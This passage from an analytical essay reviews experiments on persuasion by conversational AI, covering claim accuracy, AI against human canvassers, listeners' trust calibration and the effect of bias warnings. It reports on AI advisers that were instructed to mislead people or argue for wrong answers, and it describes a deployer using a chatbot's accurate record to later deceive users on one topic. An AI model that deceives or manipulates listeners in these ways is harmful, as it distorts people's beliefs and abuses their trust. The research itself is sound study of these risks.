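*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the British study that Stafford discussed, includes the largest of these checks. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which language models tried to persuade people of a set view on one of 707 political issues. The models ranged from very small ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most advanced at the time but are now well behind. No human persuaders took part, so the results show how accuracy varies between AI systems but not how AI compares with people.

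GPT-4o extracted every checkable claim from the models' messages, 466,769 in all. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100, and the researchers counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. They also hired two professional fact-checkers to review 198 of the messages. The fact-checkers' scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.84, and their counts of the claims at 0.87. This is good agreement, but all 198 messages came from a single version of GPT-4o, so it is weaker evidence that GPT-4o reliably checks messages from models that make more claims and get more of them wrong.

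Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, though the models differed widely. Among models that the researchers trained for conversation in the same way, larger ones were more accurate. Among the companies' own products, newer and larger models weren't reliably more accurate. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for a small Llama model. GPT-3.5, though more than two years older than GPT-4.5, was about 13 percentage points more accurate.

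Instructions to concentrate on facts and evidence were the most effective at persuading people, but they also made the most persuasive models less accurate. The share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for a version of GPT-4o from March 2025. For GPT-4.5 it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Accuracy fell even though the models were told to give high-quality facts. They were also told to give many, and GPT-4o went from fewer than 10 claims in a conversation to more than 25, so it may have run out of accurate ones.

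Training for persuasion had mixed effects on accuracy. In one method, a separate model predicted which of at least twelve possible replies would change the listener's mind most, and the chatbot sent that one. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale of agreement but cut their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. In another method, models learned to imitate persuasive conversations, which made them 4.9 points more accurate but no more persuasive. The biggest change came from OpenAI's own retraining of GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025. The later version was 3.5 points more persuasive and 12.5 points less accurate, but the researchers couldn't see what the company had changed.

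Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues then picked out the conversations they expected to be most persuasive, given the model, its instructions and its training. The AI made an average of 22.1 claims in each of these, and 29.7% were inaccurate. In the average conversation it made 5.6 claims, and 16.0% were inaccurate. (That is lower than the 19% for all claims together, probably because conversations with more claims were less accurate and count for more in the total.) Multiplying these gives about 6.6 inaccurate claims and 15.5 accurate ones in the most persuasive conversations, compared with 0.9 and 4.7 in the average one. That is about seven times as many inaccurate claims and three times as many accurate ones.

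The inaccurate claims look more like a by-product of making so many claims than the cause of the persuasion. The researchers found that inaccurate claims had no extra persuasive effect across all the conditions in the study, after accounting for the total number of claims. Telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive either, though this is weak evidence because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. If the errors are a by-product, a campaign with a reasonable case might lose little persuasive power by making its chatbot accurate. A campaign with a false conclusion would lose more, since the truth constraint in the conspiracy experiments made GPT-4o much less persuasive.

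### One system, two candidates

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), the other study Stafford discussed, had AI models argue for one of the two leading candidates, chosen at random for each participant, before the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Lin and colleagues found larger persuasive effects than video advertisements typically have, but they did not compare the AI's accuracy with that of advertisements, and they had no human canvassers for comparison.

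An AI model with access to the web scored the accuracy of the messages from 0 to 100. The average was around 80 in Canada and Poland. Lin and colleagues found that models arguing for the candidate on the right made more inaccurate claims in Canada, Poland and the United States. The gap was about 3 points in Canada, 6 in Poland and 22 in the United States, where the candidates were Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. The researchers also had twelve other models write opening messages to the same kinds of American voters, and found the same gap.

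A biased fact-checker could produce a gap like this, so the researchers tested theirs. On 207 news articles, its scores matched the average verdict of three professional fact-checkers more closely than the professionals' verdicts matched one another. The researchers also showed 80 of its assessments to a panel of about 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans, who on average agreed with every one, so political bias seems an unlikely explanation. But the scores reflect more than falsehood. One message that praised Harris for her openness scored 0 for being subjective and one-sided, even though the checker's explanation included the caveat that this made the message's factual accuracy hard to judge. Scoring single claims, as in the Levers study, avoids some of this problem.

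The models had instructions to be fact-based. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, in a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), conclude that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know", and so spread uneven inaccuracies even when deployers instruct the models to be truthful. If so, two honest campaigns could give the same model matching instructions and still mislead voters to different degrees. We can't tell whether human canvassers for the same candidates would have shown the same gap. If they would, the gap comes from the cases they had to make and isn't specific to AI.

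### AI against canvassers and debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI out-persuaded canvassers and champion debaters. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they had 6,923 people talk by text with an AI system or a human persuader, or with an AI about a neutral topic. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and were instructed to rely on information. In three of the four experiments, the subject was a British policy, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved participants, compared with the neutral conversation, and how much further AI moved them.

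| Human persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers tried to help the debaters perform well. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI and reviewed their old conversations to see what it would have said in their place. In the fourth experiment, canvassers asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Claude Opus 4.6 raised about 15 pence more per person than the canvassers did.

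These effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. The remaining 0.4 points could have been due to chance. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on how people responded to a new request a few months later.

AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. It sent 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to about the same length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under these limits, listeners also thought AI's arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less, though they found it more human.

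Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues attribute this to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. AI made about 37 claims when it could write freely and about 12 when it couldn't. Across thirteen groups of AI and human persuaders, claim density accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. After adjusting for it, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. The number of accurate claims accounted for less, 75%, which suggests that people respond to the number of claims whether or not they are true.

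Claim density probably isn't the whole explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 (54%) more claims per conversation, which implies a rise from about 3 to about 4.6. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive, so each of the debaters' claims may have been more persuasive. It is also unclear why extra claims persuade. Each one might add a little support, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one consideration that matters to a particular listener. Changing one's mind for either reason would be fairly rational. But listeners might also treat the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, and Joan would then be responding to the length of the chatbot's list rather than the reasons on it.

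Hackenburg and colleagues ran an automated fact-check on both the AI's and the human persuaders' messages. They report that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. This is close to a direct test of step 5, and the result depends on the model. McKenna said we lacked a reason to trust AI less than people, but we now have one for the less accurate models. The more accurate models pass his test, even when compared with people who argue professionally.

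### Arguing for right and wrong answers

It can be hard to tell which side of a policy debate is right, so researchers have also tested persuaders on questions with known answers. Jones and colleagues used questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. They assigned each persuader a right or wrong answer to defend. GPT-5.5 then checked all 3,563 conversations from their four experiments and marked those in which the persuader said something false or misleading.

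The raw totals make AI look slightly worse. AI persuaders said something false in 51% of conversations and human persuaders in 49%. For misleading statements the figures were 37% and 25%. But people acted as persuaders only in the fourth experiment, while the AI figures also include experiments in which some AI persuaders had to defend wrong answers every time. Within the fourth experiment, where GPT-5 and the human persuaders had the same kinds of assignment, the share of conversations containing a false statement was:

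| Assigned answer | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 96% | 88% |
| Right | 4.8% | 35% |

After adjusting for the persuaders' assigned positions, Jones and colleagues found that the odds of a false statement were more than five times as high for people as for GPT-5. Both usually said false things when they had to defend a falsehood, GPT-5 a little more often. But people said false things much more often than GPT-5 in conversations where the truth would have served their purpose.

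GPT-5's unnecessary falsehoods were mostly wrong details in otherwise correct arguments. Nearly half came from the billiard-ball question, where it kept getting the scaled-down height of Mount Everest wrong. People made false claims on all sorts of questions. One said that Everest isn't even a mile tall, and another that helium makes a balloon defy gravity. It isn't clear whether they were mistaken or were trying to improve their case, but those who had answered a question correctly beforehand were about as likely to make false claims as those who hadn't.

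An honest campaign that used GPT-5 in place of these people would probably have spread fewer falsehoods. McKenna had this comparison in mind when he set bad actors aside, and AI does better here than his argument requires. However, the human persuaders were online volunteers, and many of them knew little about the subjects they were arguing about. A physics teacher would have made fewer mistakes, and people who need help with physics can sometimes find one.

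The coding of misleading statements is less dependable. Two people who coded a sample by hand often disagreed about them, with an agreement score of 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Persuaders made misleading statements without also making false ones in only 1.4% of conversations. This fits poorly with Costello and colleagues' suggestion that models often mislead people using true claims. But misleading people this way is hard to spot, and a question with two possible answers gives a persuader less opportunity to do it than a conspiracy theory does. When listeners initially disagreed with the AI, it was more likely to persuade them in conversations with misleading statements, but false statements had no clear link with success.

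### What listeners end up believing

A persuader's accuracy matters mostly because it affects the listener's. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) measured this effect directly in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They gave 888 people a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and paid them for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted about each question with a paid human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The human persuaders earned more when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

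| Share of answers correct | With Claude | With a person |
|---|---|---|
| Persuader argued for the right answer | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| Persuader argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right, so Claude raised scores more than human persuaders did when arguing for right answers, and lowered them about twice as much when arguing for wrong ones. A later experiment with DeepSeek v3 had no human persuaders, but the model's effects were similar. Quiz takers got 75.3% right alone, 83.6% when the model argued for right answers and 57.8% when it argued for wrong ones.

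Whether a listener is better off with Claude or a person therefore depends on how often each argues for the right answer. Suppose both do so with probability *p*. A listener can then expect to score 82.4*p* + 55.1(1 − *p*) percent with Claude and 78.0*p* + 62.4(1 − *p*) percent with a person. The listener does better with Claude if *p* is above about 62%. Claude's listener does better than someone working alone if *p* is above about 55%, while 50% is enough for a person's listener.

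These thresholds are rough, because listeners might respond differently to a persuader who was usually honest. They also change over time. Liu and colleagues found that Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while the human persuaders' success held steady. Claude's lead seemed to come partly from its use of words like "completely" and "totally", but this explanation may not apply to other models, because the AI systems that were more persuasive than the debaters used fewer such words than people did.

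### Three ways to keep score

Suppose Joan's chatbot makes 37 claims about the tax and 10% are false, while Peter's canvasser makes 4.6 claims and 30% are false. The numbers of claims are the averages for unrestricted AI and for the coached debaters, but the error rates are invented.

Suppose also that 40 facts bear on the tax and that a listener starts out right about a share *b* of them. Each claim concerns a different fact, and the listener believes every claim. If a persuader makes *n* claims and a share *a* of them are true, the listener ends up right about a share *b* + *n*(*a* − *b*)/40 of the facts.

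| | Chatbot | Canvasser |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that are false | 10% | 30% |
| False claims | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| True claims | 33.3 | 3.2 |
| Listener's final accuracy, starting from 50% | 87% | 52% |
| Listener's final accuracy, starting from 95% | 90% | 92% |

A smaller share of the chatbot's claims are false, but it makes more false claims in total than the canvasser. Which of them leaves the listener with more accurate beliefs depends on how accurate her beliefs were before. A persuader helps her if its claims are more accurate than the beliefs they replace, and making more claims increases the help or the harm. With these figures, the chatbot leaves her better informed than the canvasser would unless she was already right about more than 93% of the facts.

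The same formula gives a less favorable result for the most persuasive conversations in the Levers study. They had four times as many claims as the average conversation, but nearly twice the error rate. A listener would learn more from them than from an average conversation only if she started out right about less than roughly 66% of the facts.

The right measure of accuracy depends on what we want to know. If Joan is deciding whether to believe the chatbot's next claim, she needs to know what share of its claims are false. A newspaper correcting the falsehoods in a campaign needs to know how many there are. To judge whether the conversation helped Joan, we need to know how accurate her beliefs were before and after it.

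Even knowing how accurate her factual beliefs end up may not settle that, because accurate claims can still mislead by omission. David Rand, a senior author on both the Levers and election studies, gives this warning in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

### The comparison nobody has made

In the quiz and in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, whether a persuader argued for the truth was random, so the results show how honest and dishonest persuaders affect people but not how common each kind is. The canvassers and debaters had more freedom in what they said, and the researchers checked their claims. But the researchers mainly measured whether listeners changed their opinions, and didn't test whether they knew more about the policies afterwards.

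To find out, researchers would need a campaign's chatbot, running on the campaign's real instructions, and the canvassers the campaign would otherwise send. Both would talk to similar voters about the same tax. The researchers would check every claim and test the voters before and after on the relevant facts, including facts the persuaders left out. They would probably need to test the voters again some months later, since the effects on opinion faded so much.

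Studies comparing AI and human persuaders would also need a control group of voters who talked to neither. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the effect of AI persuasion depends on what it replaces, and that much existing political advocacy is itself selective or misleading. But many of the people a chatbot reaches would never have talked to a canvasser or read a leaflet, so for them the fair comparison is with what they already believed.

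## Whether listeners can tell reliable persuaders from unreliable ones

Joan does not know how often the campaign's chatbot is wrong, so she has to decide whether to believe it as they talk. Peter has to do the same with his canvasser. If Peter is better at noticing when to doubt his source, he will come away with fewer false beliefs than Joan, even if the two sources make the same number of mistakes.

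### What people watch for in each other

The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and his colleagues argued in 2010 that people look for reasons to doubt what a speaker says while they are still working out what the speaker means, rather than deciding later whether to check it. Sperber and his colleagues call this epistemic vigilance.

*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) describes the cues people use to judge whether a speaker is reliable. They consider what the speaker knows, whether she means well and how often she has been right before. They notice how she talks, since hesitation can be a sign of doubt and too much confidence a sign of bluffing. They also consider what is at stake, and whether her claims fit together and agree with what they already know. Some of this sensitivity may be innate, but people also learn it, as they learned to discount advertisements over the twentieth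 century.

The psychologist Hugo Mercier has collected evidence that these defences work fairly well. Most propaganda and advertising campaigns change few minds, because people are sceptical of claims that conflict with what they believe or come from unfamiliar sources. But when people look for reasons to doubt a claim and find none, they tend to accept it. This saves effort but leaves them exposed to unreliable sources that give no warning signs.

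### Signals that mean less in a machine

Maynard suggests that some signs of reliability in people are not signs of reliability in chatbots. When a canvasser explains tax policy clearly, a listener can infer that the canvasser has probably thought about it, because most people can't explain clearly what they don't understand. A chatbot writes just as clearly when it is wrong. A person who patiently answers ten questions is giving up time, which suggests goodwill, but a chatbot gives up nothing by being patient.

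He calls these features "honest non-signals". They are honest because the chatbot really is fluent and helpful, and non-signals because the listener can't infer from them what she could infer about a person. Advertisers' boasts also take little effort to produce, but everyone knows this and knows that the advertiser wants to sell something. A chatbot's answer looks as if it took effort, responds to exactly what Joan asked and has no obvious motive behind it.

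McKenna set aside people who use AI to deceive. Maynard's hypothesis still matters here because, if it is right, a chatbot could lead people to trust it more than they should even when its deployer is honest.

It is mostly a hypothesis, though, and part of Maynard's case for it is mistaken. He cites the British study of nearly 77,000 people as showing that AI messages changed attitudes more than human-written ones, but the study included no human persuaders. Later experiments with canvassers and debaters did find that AI was more persuasive. Also, the motive is missing only with some chatbots. If Joan knows that a campaign runs her chatbot, she has the same reason to be suspicious as Peter does.

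A defender of the symmetry argument can add that vigilance often fails with people too. In laboratory tests, people usually do only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths. Experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which people argued by text for answers they hadn't chosen, provide some related evidence. Human advisers defending their own original answer persuaded 50% of the listeners who disagreed with them, compared with 48% when arguing against it.

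The results behind that average differed with the advisers' own beliefs. When the assigned answer was wrong, advisers who had originally given that answer persuaded 43% of listeners, while those who had originally rejected it persuaded only 26%. Listeners may have sensed that something was wrong, or the advisers may have struggled to argue for something they didn't believe. Either way, people seem less persuasive when they argue for what they know to be false.

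Most of the cues that Maynard lists are also weaker in text. Jones and colleagues didn't tell participants whether their adviser was a person or an AI. Of those who had talked with an AI, 94% recognised it as one, but 53% of those who had talked with a person also thought they had talked with an AI. So the difference between how well listeners can judge a person's reliability and how well they can judge an AI's may be smaller in text than in a conversation on Peter's doorstep.

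### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones and colleagues ran experiments to test whether people adjust their trust in an AI to its accuracy. Participants first answered thirty reasoning questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, one at a time, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

The AI adviser built a track record over the first four conversations. Depending on the participant's group, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. It agreed with the participant's original answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two, so it couldn't earn trust just by agreeing more often. In the fifth, it always disagreed, and the researchers recorded how many participants switched to its answer. The researchers told it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things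 up. In the first two experiments, participants knew only that they were talking with "an advisor" who might not always be correct.

The first experiment had 123 students and used GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer. The second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that nobody told them the correct answers. In both, the fifth question was one the student had been unsure about.

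In the third experiment, 420 students were randomly assigned to get feedback or not. This time, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the AI always argued for a wrong answer on it. About half of the students talked with the AI, and the others saw only a one-line hint from it. The table shows how many of those who talked with the AI switched to its answer in the fifth conversation.

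| Fifth question | Feedback | AI always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student was unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Student was unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Student was sure and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Student was sure and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

The students trusted an AI with a good record much more than one with a bad record when they got feedback, but the record made no clear difference when they didn't. In the third experiment, the AI that was never right did slightly better (48% against 38%), but that could be due to chance.

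The 67% is less reassuring than it looks. The students had good reason to trust an AI that had just been right four times in a row, but trusting it led most of them to give up a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of. A deployer could exploit this by having a chatbot give accurate answers for months and then mislead people about the one thing the deployer cares about. Feedback on the earlier answers would make the deception more effective.

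The students who got no feedback noticed some of the AI's mistakes. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, an always-right AI persuaded 83% of the students who disagreed with it, while a never-right one persuaded 53%. Many students therefore rejected false answers when they were confident of the true ones. They also said afterwards that the never-right AI had been wrong more often than the always-right one. But on a question they were unsure about, they followed both equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

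Even with feedback, people sometimes followed an adviser they considered unreliable. In the first experiment, students who had seen the AI get four questions wrong rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them took its advice on the fifth. They also couldn't tell why it was wrong. The AI had instructions to mislead them, but they thought it about equally likely that it was making honest mistakes.

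The results with one-line hints suggest that fluency doesn't explain all of this. The hints gave only an answer, without any argument, flattery or sign of effort. They changed fewer minds than conversations did (17% compared with 42%), so conversation clearly made the AI more persuasive. But people failed to learn from the AI's record about as much with hints as with conversations. Without feedback, 19% of students took the hint if earlier hints had always been right, compared with 16% if they had always been wrong. The simplest explanation is that people can't learn how accurate a source is if they never find out whether it was right.

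### Human advisers and track records

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Everyone who received advice also got feedback, and before the fifth conversation the advisers had been right either every time or half the time. Overall, participants relied on the AI 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time. These figures include people who agreed with their adviser from the start, and the gap was larger among those who didn't. In first conversations that began with a disagreement, the AI persuaded 83% of participants and the human advisers persuaded 50%.

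Participants' trust in the AI started high and fell only after bad results. By the fifth conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded over 90% of participants, and one that had been right half the time persuaded over 55%. Human advisers with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Maynard's hypothesis might lead us to expect roughly the reverse. If people's defences suit human sources and not machines, people should be better at judging humans by their records, but in this experiment they were better at judging AI. This may be because many of the human advisers didn't understand the answers they were defending. A participant who learned that her adviser had been right about the last question might still remember how confused the explanation was. Human experts who could explain their answers might have gained more from a good record.

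Maynard also speculates that more sophisticated thinkers may be more vulnerable to AI. The experiments provide little support for this. Students who said they enjoy thinking hard were somewhat more difficult to persuade. Those who rated themselves more expert in physics, logic or probability got more of the original questions right, but they were no better at resisting the AI.

The experiments never tested human advisers without feedback, so they leave out the comparison that matters most for Joan and Peter. People didn't adjust to an AI's record when nobody told them the answers, but we don't know whether they would have done any better with a person. The participants also had no financial reason to get the answers right, and the first three experiments used students at one American university. All five conversations took place in a single session, whereas people may use the same chatbot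 for years. People may also be more stubborn about politics than about canoes and helium balloons.

### When the truth had an advantage

People might not need to know a source's record if they could recognise bad arguments. Jones and colleagues checked whether advisers persuaded more people when they argued for the right answer. They pooled the first conversations from all four experiments with the fifth conversations from every experiment except the third, where the AI had always argued for a wrong answer. In these conversations, the adviser's record couldn't explain any difference in persuasion between right and wrong answers.

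Among people who were about 50% confident in their original answers, the AI was almost as successful when arguing for a false answer as for a true one. Among those who were 90% confident, it was about 17 percentage points more successful when arguing for the truth. Nearly all of this difference arose because people who were confident and right were hard to persuade. People who were confident and wrong changed their answers almost as often as people who were unsure.

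This makes sense if people catch false arguments by comparing them with what they know. Someone who understands why a balloon rises can find the flaw in a false explanation, while someone who is guessing has nothing to compare it with. In the third experiment, the advantage appeared in conversations but not with one-line hints. This fits the same account, because an argument for a falsehood may contain a mistake that people can spot, and a hint includes no argument to examine.

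However, it offers Joan limited protection. People were at least 90% confident in only about a fifth of their original answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People are also more likely to ask a chatbot about things they don't know. Some of the AI's disadvantage when defending falsehoods came from conceding the point, which a better model might do less often. GPT-5 never conceded in the fourth experiment.

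The fourth experiment also allows a comparison with people. These are the shares of participants who switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation:

| Adviser | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% |

The human advisers were about twice as likely to convince someone of a true answer as of a false one, while the AI was about 1.2 times as likely. This difference is similar to the one between the ordinary persuader and the super-persuader, whose likelihood ratios were 3 and 1.19. If half of an adviser's answers are right, listeners should be about 66% confident in an answer that a human adviser convinced them of, but only about 55% confident in one that the AI convinced them of.

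We shouldn't rely too heavily on this result, because the difference between the human and AI truth advantages could be due to chance, and an AI free to choose its own position wouldn't argue for falsehoods half the time. Still, it is the first sign in these experiments that listeners may do anything better with people. Although they made more use of an AI's record, they perhaps made more use of what a person actually said.

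### Whether warnings and labels help

If people trust AI too readily, an obvious remedy is to warn them. Researchers tested this in a study of about 2,500 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Participants wrote about political issues while an AI system suggested how to complete their sentences. According to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, the researchers gave the system left-wing views on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right-wing views on fracking and voting rights for convicts. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists standardised testing in schools as another topic.

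Participants' views moved towards the system's, and reading similar suggestions as static text had less effect. Some participants got a warning about the bias beforehand and others learned of it afterwards, but Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". Most participants didn't think the suggestions were biased or notice that their views had changed.

The result fits an earlier experiment with GPT-3. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. An assistant that favoured one side changed what people wrote and what they said in a survey afterwards.

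*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests why a warning might not help. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant chose which ideas they saw. Someone who writes about the tax with a biased assistant could reject every weak suggestion and still never think of the best argument against the tax. A warning makes her examine the suggestions more carefully, but there may be nothing wrong with them. The study wasn't designed to show cause and effect, so this explanation is promising but not established.

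Warning people that an AI is politically biased can make it less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held economic views that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that GPT-4.1's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. In the strongest version of the warning, they also saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. GPT-4.1, instructed to stay truthful, then tried to change all the participants' minds.

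Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with the strongest warning. Both party warnings reduced the AI's persuasive effect more than a general notice that models can be biased and that companies try to correct this. People who had read the strongest warning kept paying attention, and they wrote and argued more.

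If the economists are right, the warning made people's beliefs less accurate here, because the AI was correcting mistakes. A warning improves calibration only if it makes people doubt false claims more than true ones, or if they had been trusting the source too much. Suppose a chatbot moves people ten points towards the truth when it argues for something true, and ten points away when it argues for something false. If it argues for the truth 80% of the time, people gain six points on average. A warning that weakens every argument by 28% reduces that gain to 4.3 points. If the chatbot argued for falsehoods 80% of the time, the same warning would reduce people's average loss, but only from six points to 4.3.

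Labels that only disclose the use of AI may be just as undiscriminating. In *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, Karabelnicoff and Madsen showed 232 professionals workplace emails in which one employee advised another. People had written all the emails, but half the participants saw "Edited by ChatGPT" at the end. Participants estimated how likely the recipient was to follow the advice, both before and after reading the advice.

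The AI label lowered the change in participants' estimates by about 7 points out of 100. A reliable sender raised it by about 21 points and a strong argument by about 19, and neither effect clearly depended on the label. So participants gave AI emails less weight by a roughly constant amount and otherwise judged the emails as usual. But they were predicting how someone else would react, and might not have given less weight to AI advice addressed to themselves.

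In another experiment, reported in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave 189 British participants advice about everyday moral dilemmas, such as whether a man who has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200 should keep his promise after finding that he could get $300 online. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but only half of the participants knew it came from an AI. The other half believed it came from a philosopher with a PhD. Although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI, the advice influenced both groups about equally.

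The evidence on labels is therefore mixed, as was the evidence from the earlier studies of people who didn't know they were talking with an AI. No experiment here shows that a label helps people tell an AI's true claims from its false ones, and we have little reason to expect it to, since both would carry the same label.

### Deferring to advice and weighing reasons

Landes and colleagues also wanted to know how the advice worked. A listener might defer, believing something because the adviser said it, or she might weigh the reasons, in which case she can see that an argument is good even if she completely distrusts the adviser. Rational persuasion requires her to change her mind because she recognises the reasons. If Joan hardly considers the fairness argument and supports the tax because the chatbot recommended it, the chatbot hasn't rationally persuaded her, however good the argument was.

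In their second experiment, 490 people first tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI. It gave half of them sensible advice and the other half nearly useless advice, such as telling a person with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and keep at least three kinds of potted plants. It then gave everyone competent advice about one of the dilemmas. People who had seen the bad advice trusted AdviceAI much less, but its later advice influenced them just as much.

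That would be reasonable if they were weighing the reasons, since a reason can be good no matter who gives it. The third experiment tested this on 663 people. AdviceAI always recommended the selfish option, such as selling the laptop to the highest bidder. Some people saw good reasons for this, others saw only a restatement of the dilemma, and others saw absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at the lower price.

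Giving good reasons for a recommendation made it no more persuasive than giving none. A recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points out of 100 towards the selfish option, while one with absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people were deferring to advice that seemed good enough. People checked a recommendation for obvious nonsense and gave it some weight if they found none.

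Another possible explanation is that the good reasons added nothing because people already knew them. The main argument for the selfish option is that the man would get an extra $100, which people could work out from the restated dilemma. No group saw the restatement without a recommendation, so we can't tell how much of the change came from thinking about the dilemma again. The result also doesn't carry over easily to policy, where the more persuasive AI systems offer more facts, many of which will be new to the listener.

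If the researchers' interpretation is right, though, the weakness seems to be in how people take advice from anyone, since participants deferred to the supposed philosopher as much as to the AI. Asking people how they were persuaded also has limits. Participants who saw good reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink, but their views had shifted no more than those of participants who saw none.

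### Equal reliability with unequal results

Calibration means trusting a source as much as its accuracy warrants. McKenna's argument covers how accurate sources are and how much trust they deserve, but not how much people actually trust them. Two sources that deserve equal trust can still leave people with different beliefs if people trust one more than the other.

The fifth conversations with human advisers and GPT-5 show how this could happen. Suppose that a listener disagrees with her adviser about a question with two possible answers, and that the adviser is right with probability *r*. If *t* is the share of listeners who switch when the adviser is right and *f* is the share who switch when it is wrong, the share who end up with the right answer is *rt* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *f*). The rates that Jones and colleagues found would give these results:

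| How often the adviser is right | Listeners right after talking with a person | Listeners right after talking with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66% | 58% |
| 70% | 66% | 66% |
| 90% | 65% | 74% |

In each row, the person and the AI are equally reliable. Listeners resist the AI's advice less, whether it is right or wrong, so they do better with the AI when both advisers are usually right and with the person when both are often wrong. These figures are only illustrative, since listeners would probably respond differently if an adviser's record changed. But they show that one of two equally reliable sources can still be better for a listener, and that listeners can gain as well as lose from believing AI more readily.

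McKenna could accept all of this. If people trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, that is a fact about them, and it doesn't make the AI a worse source than an equally accurate person. His conclusion about rationality would also still hold when listeners have no evidence that the source is unreliable. But he couldn't conclude that AI persuasion is harmless whenever AI is as accurate as people. Listeners would also have to be as good at catching an AI's mistakes as they are at catching people's, and the evidence on this is limited and mixed.

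Joan is in a particularly weak position because nobody will tell her the right answer after the conversation. If the tax becomes law, it will take years to find out whether revenue rises, and people will disagree about the cause. She could test the chatbot by asking about things she knows well, such as her trade or the history of her town. But the students who got no feedback caught their adviser making mistakes about things they knew and still followed it on questions they were unsure about. Joan would have to count the mistakes and let the total affect what she believes about tax. If she caught the chatbot inventing figures about her town and still believed what it said about the other country, she would be ignoring an undercutting defeater, and her belief would be irrational even if it turned out to be true.

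## Whether equally reliable sources have equal effects on a society

Suppose the campaign's chatbot is right exactly as often as Peter's canvasser, and people are equally good at catching the mistakes of each. Joan's belief is then no worse than Peter's, but their town could still be worse off if everyone did what Joan did. McKenna sees nothing irrational in changing your mind because of an AI's arguments, but thinks the main danger of persuasive AI is this kind of harm to society.

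### The marketplace of arguments

McKenna starts from the fact that most disputed questions have good arguments on several sides. Nobody can think of all these arguments alone, so people rely on one another for them. Friends supply them informally, while newspapers, think tanks and universities supply them to the public. He calls this supply the "marketplace of arguments".

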